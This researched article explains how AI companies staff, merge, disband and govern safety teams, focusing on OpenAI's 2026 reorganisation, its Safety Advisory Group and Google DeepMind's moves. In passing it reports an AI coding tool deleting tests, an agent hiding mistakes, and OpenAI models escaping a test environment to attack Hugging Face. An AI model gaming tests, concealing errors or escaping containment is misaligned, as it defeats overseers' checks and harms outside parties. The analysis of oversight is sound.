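# How AI companies keep, reorganise and fund safety research

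## What safety research at an AI company consists of

Safety research at an artificial intelligence (AI) company is the study of how the company's own models could fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. The best-known companies that do it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Concern about large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. All three also compete to build and sell the technology. They employ safety researchers in teams that they create, merge and sometimes close. They also pay outsiders to do safety research and make public promises about the work. Since 2023, much of the argument about these companies has been over whether such work lasts once a company's priorities change.

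A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later rounds of training. This threshold measures compute, the computing capacity that a company uses to train, run and study models. The law places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of firms the law covers.

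### The kinds of work

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI coding tool to repair a program that fails its tests, and the tool might delete the tests instead of fixing the program. An alignment researcher would look for what in the training rewarded that shortcut and change it. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers that people would judge helpful more likely. This works less well when the judges cannot tell good work from bad, as with a very long piece of code. Researchers have therefore tried having a second model grade answers against written principles, or having two copies of a model debate before a human judge. Delaney and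 colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed 39 per cent as work on improving human feedback.

Another 24 per cent dealt with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Developers can read every number inside a model, but reading them does not explain why the model produced a given answer. If a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan, for example, an interpretability researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies flattery, suppress it, and check whether the praise stops. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers found patterns in a medium-sized language model that corresponded to concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening patterns. The researchers claimed only that the method might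 plausibly be useful for safety.

Preparedness work means testing whether a model could enable severe harm, for example through biology or cyberattack, and planning safeguards. To test for cyberattack ability, staff put a new model in a replica of an office computer network and record how far it gets in breaking in without human help. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included developing threat models (accounts of who might do what harm, and how), running capability tests and setting risk thresholds.

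Safeguards against misuse protect a model from people who try to abuse it. For example, a fraudster might claim to be writing a novel and ask a chatbot for an email in the style of a well-known bank. A filter can detect the request, block the reply and flag the account. Such filters draw on research into robustness, or reliable behaviour on unusual or deliberately misleading input. Researchers also study unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model. In one unlearning experiment that Delaney and colleagues review, researchers altered the weights that carried dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. The model's scores on questions about those subjects fell almost to the level of guessing, with very small losses on general tests.

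Research on social effects covers people who use AI as its makers expect. A study might compare how much pupils remember of homework they did with and without a chatbot. Anthropic has a team for such questions, and its *Societal Impacts* page features a study in which nearly 81,000 users described how they use AI, what they hope for from it and what they fear.

These kinds of work overlap with one another and with ordinary product development. Human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Counts of safety researchers or papers can differ widely depending on how they classify such work. The mix of work also changes over time. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers published research across the field and not only in companies, found that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per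 cent in 2025, while papers on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers up to July 2024 on controlling a model that might act against its developer's wishes. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included containment in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in its heading for the research stage and close monitoring in its heading for internal use.

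### Which work needs a developer's own models

Much of this research can be done outside AI companies. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability well suited to universities because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models and can publish the results. Outside researchers can also survey a released chatbot's users and, with an account, try to get past its filters. They don't have the company's records of what users typed, though Anthropic gave external researchers aggregate usage data in a pilot.

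Preparedness work and much alignment research are harder to do from outside the company, because they often study models it has not released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains why these internal models matter. They are more capable than the public ones, they often have access to training infrastructure and company code, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. Some are never released, so they don't go through the outside testing that accompanies a product launch. A researcher who wants to know how an unwanted behaviour arose in training also needs checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), the training data, and compute to run experiments on them.

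Outsiders can get more access to a company's models than the public has if the company agrees. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described outside access as still often limited to sending a model questions and reading the replies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reported that external evaluators had not yet piloted access to the internals of closed models.

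On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will serve as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training runs, and that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give the evaluators selected unreleased models, training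 data, and compute for independent tests.

Outside assessors still see less than an employee doing the same research would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. METR had written in October that outside researchers running experiments would ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited that passage to criticise the new programme.

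### Team, function and commitment

A safety team is a named group with its own leader whose main job is safety work. The safety function is the safety work a company does, whichever team does it. A safety commitment is a promise about that work. People often treat the three as the same thing, which causes a lot of confusion.

Companies put many of their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. If tests show that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the policy might require stronger filters before release. Readers can look for signs of compliance in the system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and allows them to include the required summaries of risk assessments in a system card.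 OpenAI (2026) now has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

A company can dissolve a safety team and continue its work with fewer people. For example, a hypothetical company called Alder AI has a twelve-person Biological Risk Team that tests every new model before release, and the team's head can delay a release for a month. Alder then dissolves the team. Five members move to the group that runs all model testing, four go to product security and three resign. The tests still run before each release, on the same number of chips, and the head of testing takes over the power to delay a release.

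Now suppose that Alder keeps the team, its name and its page on the company website. Management brings release dates forward, so test results arrive after the launch. It also gives half the team's chips to a product group and replaces the head's power to delay releases with a right to send a memo. The team no longer affects what Alder sells, though there is no closure for the press to report. If Alder's framework promises biological testing before every release, Alder has now broken that promise, which it did not do when it closed the team. Alder could also leave the staff alone and rewrite the framework to allow what used to be a breach.

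In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team's work among existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for each risk area all reported to its head of safety.

### Four things to watch

A company sustains its safety work if it maintains the people who do it, their resources, their authority over decisions, and the output they publish. Outsiders can see some of these far better than others.

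Outsiders learn about a company's safety staff mainly from departures, new hires and job adverts. The adverts can be ambiguous. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed a software engineer for safeguards, which is plainly a safety post, and a research scientist for reward models, whose work might serve safety, the product or both. Total numbers are guesswork. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This gives a sense of scale, but it is much too coarse to show whether one company's safety staff grew or shrank in a given year.

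The resources given to safety research are even harder to see. Compute is often the scarce resource for safety researchers, and a company can announce a share of compute for safety without showing who used it. The disclosures that California's law requires in frameworks and system cards do not include safety staff numbers, safety budgets or compute for safety work. Access to a company's internal information can fill part of the gap. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing staffing data, training compute and employee surveys.

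OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reviews a model's test results and safeguards, then recommends whether it is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These documents set out formal authority, but they don't show how often leadership has rejected the group's advice, or how often the group softened it because it expected a rejection. Occasionally a decision becomes public, as when OpenAI held back its next Astra model over safety worries, which ITPro reported. Even then, the public seldom learns who had the power to force the decision.

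Published output is the easiest of the four to count. In November 2026, Anthropic's website listed 51 posts from its Alignment team, 38 from the Frontier Red Team (which stress-tests models), 35 on interpretability and 25 on societal impacts. Companies also publish system cards, which carry some legal weight in California, where a developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But nobody is required to check the cards independently. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

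The number of papers a company publishes is a poor guide to how much safety research it does. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have sound reasons to keep some research private, since a paper on how a filter resists attack also helps attackers. Another, less public-spirited reason is commercial advantage. A drop in papers can therefore mean less research or more secrecy. California's law lets developers make redactions for trade secrets and security if they describe the nature of the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the law keeps those summaries out of public records.

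The same limit applies to assessors with unusual access. The nonprofit METR published its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's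 early warning threshold. Readers who have only the redacted report cannot fully check either judgement.

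## Where safety researchers sit and what they can stop

A company can put its safety researchers in a central team, whose leader decides what they work on, or embed them in research or product teams, where each researcher answers to the team's manager. In a mixed arrangement, a central group typically sets the tests and reviews the results while embedded staff do the daily work. A biosecurity specialist in a central team might test five models a year and know each one only from its last weeks of development. An embedded specialist might follow one model from its first training run, but she would share a manager with the people whose launch depends on her results.

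None of these arrangements determines who can stop a release. A team's reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to. A decision right is the recognised power to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release, and it need not follow the reporting line. Suppose that at Alder AI, the hypothetical company with the Biological Risk Team, the head of testing reports to the head of products, but company rules forbid any launch without her signature. Her boss can pressure her to sign, but he can't overrule her. If Alder then moves her directly under the chief executive and requires only a memo from her instead of a signature, she becomes more senior but loses her decision right.

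A reviewer's power to stop a launch also depends on whether the launch needs their approval or goes ahead unless someone objects. An unfinished review holds up a launch that needs approval, but under the second rule the reviewer has to finish in time and then object. Outsiders can rarely see these rules. For example, they can't tell from Anthropic's list of publications whether its Alignment team or its Frontier Red Team could hold up a Claude release.

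### OpenAI's merger of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026. He had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and took over the post in 2024, when Lilian Weng left for Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems (which use written rules to score a model's answers during training) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety Systems also included preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness placed the job there.

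PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises a Wired report of 10 July that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. His exit followed a reorganisation that merged safety and research, though the timing doesn't show that he left because of it. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously a vice president of research and head of alignment, took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

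TNW reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor. On 18 August, in its statement to TNW about the preparedness team, OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The leaders for each risk area therefore report to her. Jain and Glaese report up to Mark Chen, according to a newsletter commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen is in charge of making OpenAI's models more capable, so a researcher who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen works under him, three or four levels down.

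In his memo, Chen attributed the change to much faster model training and shorter release cycles at OpenAI, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He added in a statement to Wired that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

Shorter release cycles do make coordination harder. If a company has six months between training and release, a safety team can spend two weeks asking another department for a checkpoint. If it has six weeks, those two weeks are a third of the time. But a shorter cycle also makes each delay more disruptive for the people running the schedule, which puts more pressure on whoever has to ask for one. Chen discussed the coordination problem but not this pressure. He promised safety staff a part in shaping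 launch decisions, which could mean anything from a seat in the meeting to a veto.

Glaese's background counts in the merger's favour. She already ran alignment, so OpenAI's safety teams went to a manager who knew the subject from more than the product side. But TNW observed that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Staff who disliked the first arrangement had little reason to expect that having "safety" in a title would protect them in the second.

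### How the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model

OpenAI approves releases through a procedure that is separate from its reporting lines and built around an internal Safety Advisory Group. The company set out this procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* still refers readers to that document for details of how it decides on deployment.

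The procedure covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that only employees will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, such as when the company publishes a model's weights. In doubtful cases, the group makes the final decision on whether the framework applies. This is a small power, but it means a launch team can't avoid review simply by describing its new model as a minor update.

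Staff first run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group assesses whether the model has reached High capability, meaning it could significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, or Critical capability, meaning it could open up an unprecedented one. The group can decide either way or ask for a deeper study, which may involve human experts.

A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. Staff write a Safeguards Report that traces how the harm could happen, matches safeguards to each route, and estimates how much risk would remain. For a model that could help a beginner make a known toxin, the report might describe a filter on chemistry questions, the share of harmful requests it caught in tests, and the accounts OpenAI would exempt from it. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work,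 or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, so a review can affect its training as well as its launch.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and can also decide without the group's participation. The group therefore cannot itself stop a release, even if it is right about a danger. OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", so an unfinished review does not by itself hold up a launch. The board can reverse leadership's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information.

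The way members are appointed gives the group little protection from the leaders it advises. Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI says it aims to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, which is reasonable for a technical committee. But the same rule would let a chief executive replace a cautious member by waiting for their term to end.

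Under the framework, the group's recommendations should also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Leadership has to weigh safety against delay, so if the group has already scaled back its advice to limit delay, leadership counts the delay a second time. A chief executive who wanted to know the safest course regardless of schedule would have to ask for it separately.

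OpenAI does have some internal checks. It documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework. An executive who overruled the group would therefore leave a record that colleagues could ask about, if they knew enough to ask. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, from spring 2025, a former employee said that knowledge of safety procedures had been closely compartmentalised and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one anonymous account, from someone who had already left when OpenAI's latest rules were new.

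An OpenAI spokesperson also told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months and was in effect running all of the company's safety governance work, including the judgements about which safeguards a model needed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that she left OpenAI in July 2026, the month Heidecke announced his own departure. The chair is meant to rotate, so she may have handed it over earlier. Even so, OpenAI lost two people with long experience of these reviews just as it was changing the organisation around them.

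The newer documents are worded more firmly than the 2025 procedure. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough further safeguards. The company itself judges what is acceptable and records its justification, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In November 2026, OpenAI went further and described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from sealed-off research to use by employees, and again before public release. This catches problems much earlier than a check before launch would. But OpenAI also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the group sees every decision or only those that somebody chooses to send it.

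The rules could soon change again. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Safety leaders (the advisory group, the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness) can formally propose amendments to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as can the general counsel and other executives. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required.

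### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

The merged organisation soon had to stop some work. In July, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, whose online repository is a major source of open-source AI. OpenAI then found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The Free Press Journal reported that many cyber-related and Astra-related research projects would also wait until they met a tougher security standard.

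Glaese said publicly that teams had to bring their training runs up to the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted her as saying that however long this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Critics of the merger had reason to doubt that an executive with both research and safety in her title would tell researchers to wait, so the fact that she did counts as evidence against them.

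OpenAI's decision to slow its next model is weaker evidence about ordinary launches. Its models had just broken into another company, and regulators and members of Congress were asking questions. Almost any company would have stopped something in that position, however it was organised. It is also unclear whether safety staff made the decision, since TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who did. A better test would be a launch that a safety reviewer delayed when there had been no public scandal and a competitor was about to release something similar.

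### Google's move in the other direction

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the unit in August 2026 and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). His predecessor, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, stayed on to advise him and to work with Pichai on strategy, as Google explains in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Safety staff who remain in DeepMind therefore work under a leader who also has to deliver Gemini, Google's main family of models. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule when he took over.

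Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had reviewed the internal email announcing the move. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a short summary in an e-commerce newsletter, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Some staff had told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

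Google itself once argued for keeping such staff near the models. In April 2024 it moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. It had also recently moved other responsibility teams into a central trust and safety group, where it was investing more in testing. Google said these changes made responsibility clearer. They left some staff next to the developers and others outside. The 2026 team may overlap only partly with the teams that moved in 2024, but the reasoning applies to it too. If being close to the models helps people who work on responsible AI, the 90 who were taken away lose that benefit.

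If the staff's account is right, the team has lost access to the models, though it might gain some independence from the people who build Gemini. The global affairs organisation has no model to finish, so a manager there has less reason to complain that a biological test will take another week. But the organisation has a different conflict of interest. Its staff have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe and that proposed laws are too strict, and a finding that Gemini can help with a nerve agent makes both jobs harder. Testers might feel less pressure to finish early but more pressure over what they report.

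### Early influence and the power to refuse

The argument for integration is that safety researchers will prevent more harm if they work inside the research organisation than if they inspect the finished model. Many safety problems come from choices made during training, such as which behaviour the developers reward, and these choices are easiest to change before the company has used months of compute on them. People inside the research organisation hear about them sooner, and can more easily get the checkpoints, code and computing time they need to study the consequences.

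The first two steps are hard to dispute. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release, so a team that saw models only just before launch would have seen this one too late. The claim that early knowledge requires a shared boss is weaker, because a company can make a rule giving an independent team the same access. OpenAI's embedded evaluators will study unreleased models without reporting to Mark Chen, and the company could give an independent team of its own staff wider access than those evaluators have.

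A second argument for integration is more practical. TNW pointed out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", because the people writing the assessments aren't the people closest to the models. Suppose a central team reports that a coding agent hides its mistakes. The training team may dispute the test, or accept it but finish six other tasks before fixing the problem. A researcher on the training team could change the reward that afternoon. This benefit comes from working with the developers every day, and a rule about access would not provide it.

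The argument for keeping safety staff independent of the research team concerns what happens when the two disagree. Acting on some safety findings means missing a release date. The head of a research organisation answers for release dates and also influences the promotion, staffing and compute of everyone underneath. A safety researcher in that organisation therefore has a personal reason to describe an unclear result as reassuring, or to save her objections for the worst cases. This can affect her work even if she isn't a coward and her manager never threatens her. TNW reported that critics of the July merger made a shorter version of this argument, saying that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

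This argument depends on the manager caring more about the schedule than about the danger, and some managers don't. Glaese's record in alignment and the August pause are relevant here. But a company that relies on a manager's character has to choose well every time it fills the post, and OpenAI's safety systems organisation has had three heads since 2024. A separate reporting line can also only do so much, because every line ends at the chief executive, who usually wants the release as well. A separate safety chief who can only advise the chief executive can speak more freely than an embedded researcher but has no more power to stop anything.

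The arguments for integration and independence mostly concern different parts of the job. Integration helps with finding and fixing problems, which takes up most of a safety researcher's year, while independence matters when somebody has to refuse, which may happen twice a year. A company could therefore embed most of its researchers and give a few people outside the research organisation the right to hold a release. OpenAI's arrangement already includes embedded teams and an advisory group with a wider view, but not the right to hold a release.

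### Banks, airlines and nuclear plants

AI companies and their critics both cite older industries that have had to settle the same question. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, called for AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a few days earlier, compares the company's plans with practice in aviation and nuclear power. It proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks.

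Someone must be able to reject a safety case. Longstanding US regulations for nuclear plants address this in their rules on quality assurance, the checking of design, construction and operation. A plant's owner can choose among different organisational structures, but the people who check quality must have the authority and freedom to identify problems, enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety, and direct access to the managers who can act.

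Banks lean further towards separating oversight from daily work. A trading desk monitors its own risks daily, while a separate risk department sets limits and checks that the desk keeps to them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve wrote rules under which a large bank's chief risk officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. If the chief executive wants to keep a profitable position that breaks the bank's limits, the risk officer can take the matter to directors without his permission. By contrast, OpenAI's framework sends the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to leadership, which also supplies the information that the board's committee requests.

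Embedded staff can have real power, as flight dispatchers do at airlines. Under US rules for scheduled airlines, the captain and a dispatcher, who works on the ground in the airline's operations centre, share responsibility for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. If either believes the flight can't operate safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or replan it. Dispatchers work with the airline's schedulers all day, so they have the early knowledge that supporters of integration hope for. They also have the authority to cancel a flight, which supporters of independence would usually give to someone outside the operation.

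These comparisons favour a mixed arrangement, but they make the AI companies look better than they should in one respect, because a government regulator backs the dispatcher, the risk officer and the nuclear inspector. An airline that punished a dispatcher for cancelling flights would have to explain itself to the authority that licenses it to fly. OpenAI's safety staff, by contrast, have a role in release decisions mainly because of documents that the company wrote and can change.

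A dispatcher can compare the fuel on board with the fuel that the rules require, but AI reviewers often have to invent the test and then argue about what the result means. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This reliance on judgment strengthens the case for keeping reviewers close to the research, since they can't assess such evidence from a distance. It also makes reviewers easier to overrule, because an executive who wants to launch can dispute an ambiguous test result more easily than a fuel reading.

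## When a safety team counts as disbanded

A company disbands a safety team when it ends the group as a unit, so that the members no longer share a leader or a programme of work. The company may dismiss them or give them other jobs. In a merger, it combines the whole team with another one, and the members usually stay together under a new manager. If the company only renames the team, its members and work stay the same. A team can also shrink because the company doesn't replace people who leave, until too few remain to do the work. Companies rarely announce this, so outsiders may notice only when the group stops publishing.

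In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded its standalone robotics team, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*, which cites a Fortune report. The researchers joined the core research group under Mark Chen, and the applied and hardware staff joined a larger division under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI said the change would speed up its work on robots. Even if it does, the robotics team no longer exists. But a closure need not be permanent, since OpenAI shut an earlier robotics team in 2020 and started a new one in 2024.

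### Five questions

Five questions help to tell whether a company has ended a team, its work or both:

1. Does the group still have a leader whose main job is this work?
2. Do most of its staff still work together?
3. Does it still have its own budget, including compute and money to hire?
4. Does anyone in the company still pursue its research agenda?
5. Does one person still see the whole of the risk that the group studied?

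The first two questions are about the team. If the answer to both is no, the team has been disbanded, however the company describes the change. If the leader has gone but the staff still work together, the team has a vacancy or a new leader. The other three questions are about how much of the function is left.

The fifth question matters because a company can have an expert on every danger and still miss one. Suppose the lead for cyberattack finds that a new model can break into the purchasing system of a small laboratory, and the lead for biology finds that it can plan a dangerous experiment, but only for someone who can get laboratory supplies. Each rates the problem moderate. A person who read both results would see that the model could break into the purchasing system to get the supplies for the experiment, but each lead could do good work and never find this out.

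Outsiders can seldom answer all five questions, least of all the one about budgets. The test also doesn't cover a team's authority. The Biological Risk Team at Alder AI, the hypothetical company, kept its name and staff but lost half its chips and its power to delay a release. Only the budget question would show that anything was wrong.

### Three teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than the people supervising them. No such systems existed, so in an experiment published that December, the researchers had a weak model stand in for the human supervisors and label training examples for a much stronger model. They wanted to see whether the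 stronger model would simply learn the weak model's mistakes. It generally did better than the weak model, though not as well as when it was trained on correct labels.

The team lasted ten months. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, the same month Sutskever and Leike left, according to Obsolete. The company told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic in August. Leike had already gone there to lead research on much the same agenda.

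The answer to the first two questions is no, because both leaders had left and OpenAI had spread the remaining staff across other groups. The answer to the fourth is a partial yes, because alignment research continued at OpenAI. But the four-year programme had lost the people who designed it, and the work that most clearly continued it was at a competitor.

The AGI Readiness team had a broader and less technical job. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Miles Brundage, the team's leader, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready for it. He resigned in October 2024 and announced that the team would end with his departure. In its public statement, OpenAI supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry and gave no separate reason for disbanding the team.

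Brundage explained that AGI Readiness's economic research group was moving under OpenAI's new chief economist and that the other staff were dispersing. He was arranging for some projects to pass to a new team called Mission Alignment. This counts as a merger for the economists, who stayed together and kept their subject, and as a disbanding for everyone else. Nobody inherited Brundage's task of judging readiness as a whole, so the answer to the fifth question changed from yes to no on the day he left.

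Mission Alignment was then about a month old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", a post in which he planned to study how the world would change in response to AI.

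*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch and attributed the closure to routine reorganisation. The company said the staff were doing similar work but did not name their new teams. This makes the fourth question hard to answer, because outsiders don't know which teams' work to check. Achiam's post did not keep the agenda going for long, as he had left the company by August 2026, according to *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

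It is also doubtful how much of a safety team Mission Alignment was. Ropek's article ties it to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which describes alignment research. Data Phoenix quotes OpenAI calling it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". OpenAI's description fits better with Platformer's account and with the team's size, since seven people could explain a mission to a company but could hardly have aligned its models. If that description is right, OpenAI lost little alignment research by closing the team, though it did lose a group whose job was to ask whether the company was keeping to its purpose.

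### Preparedness and its changes of leader

Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The team, under a single leader, handled all the risks in its first framework, which covered cyberattack, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

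In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning, the ability of models to work through problems in steps. The company said he would still work on core AI safety, according to *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Altman announced that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over Preparedness as part of unifying the company's safety work, according to Kaur and Biswas's *OpenAI confie un nouveau projet à Madry*. Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, ran much of the team's work from day to day. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person at the company in a safety role with any real power. If this anonymous account is accurate, the team lost influence as well as its head when he moved.

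Weng left OpenAI that November. In spring 2025, Candela gave up the leadership too and joined a healthcare team, where he described himself as an intern. A spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was now distributed across multiple teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Obsolete treated this as a shake-up of the team rather than its closure.

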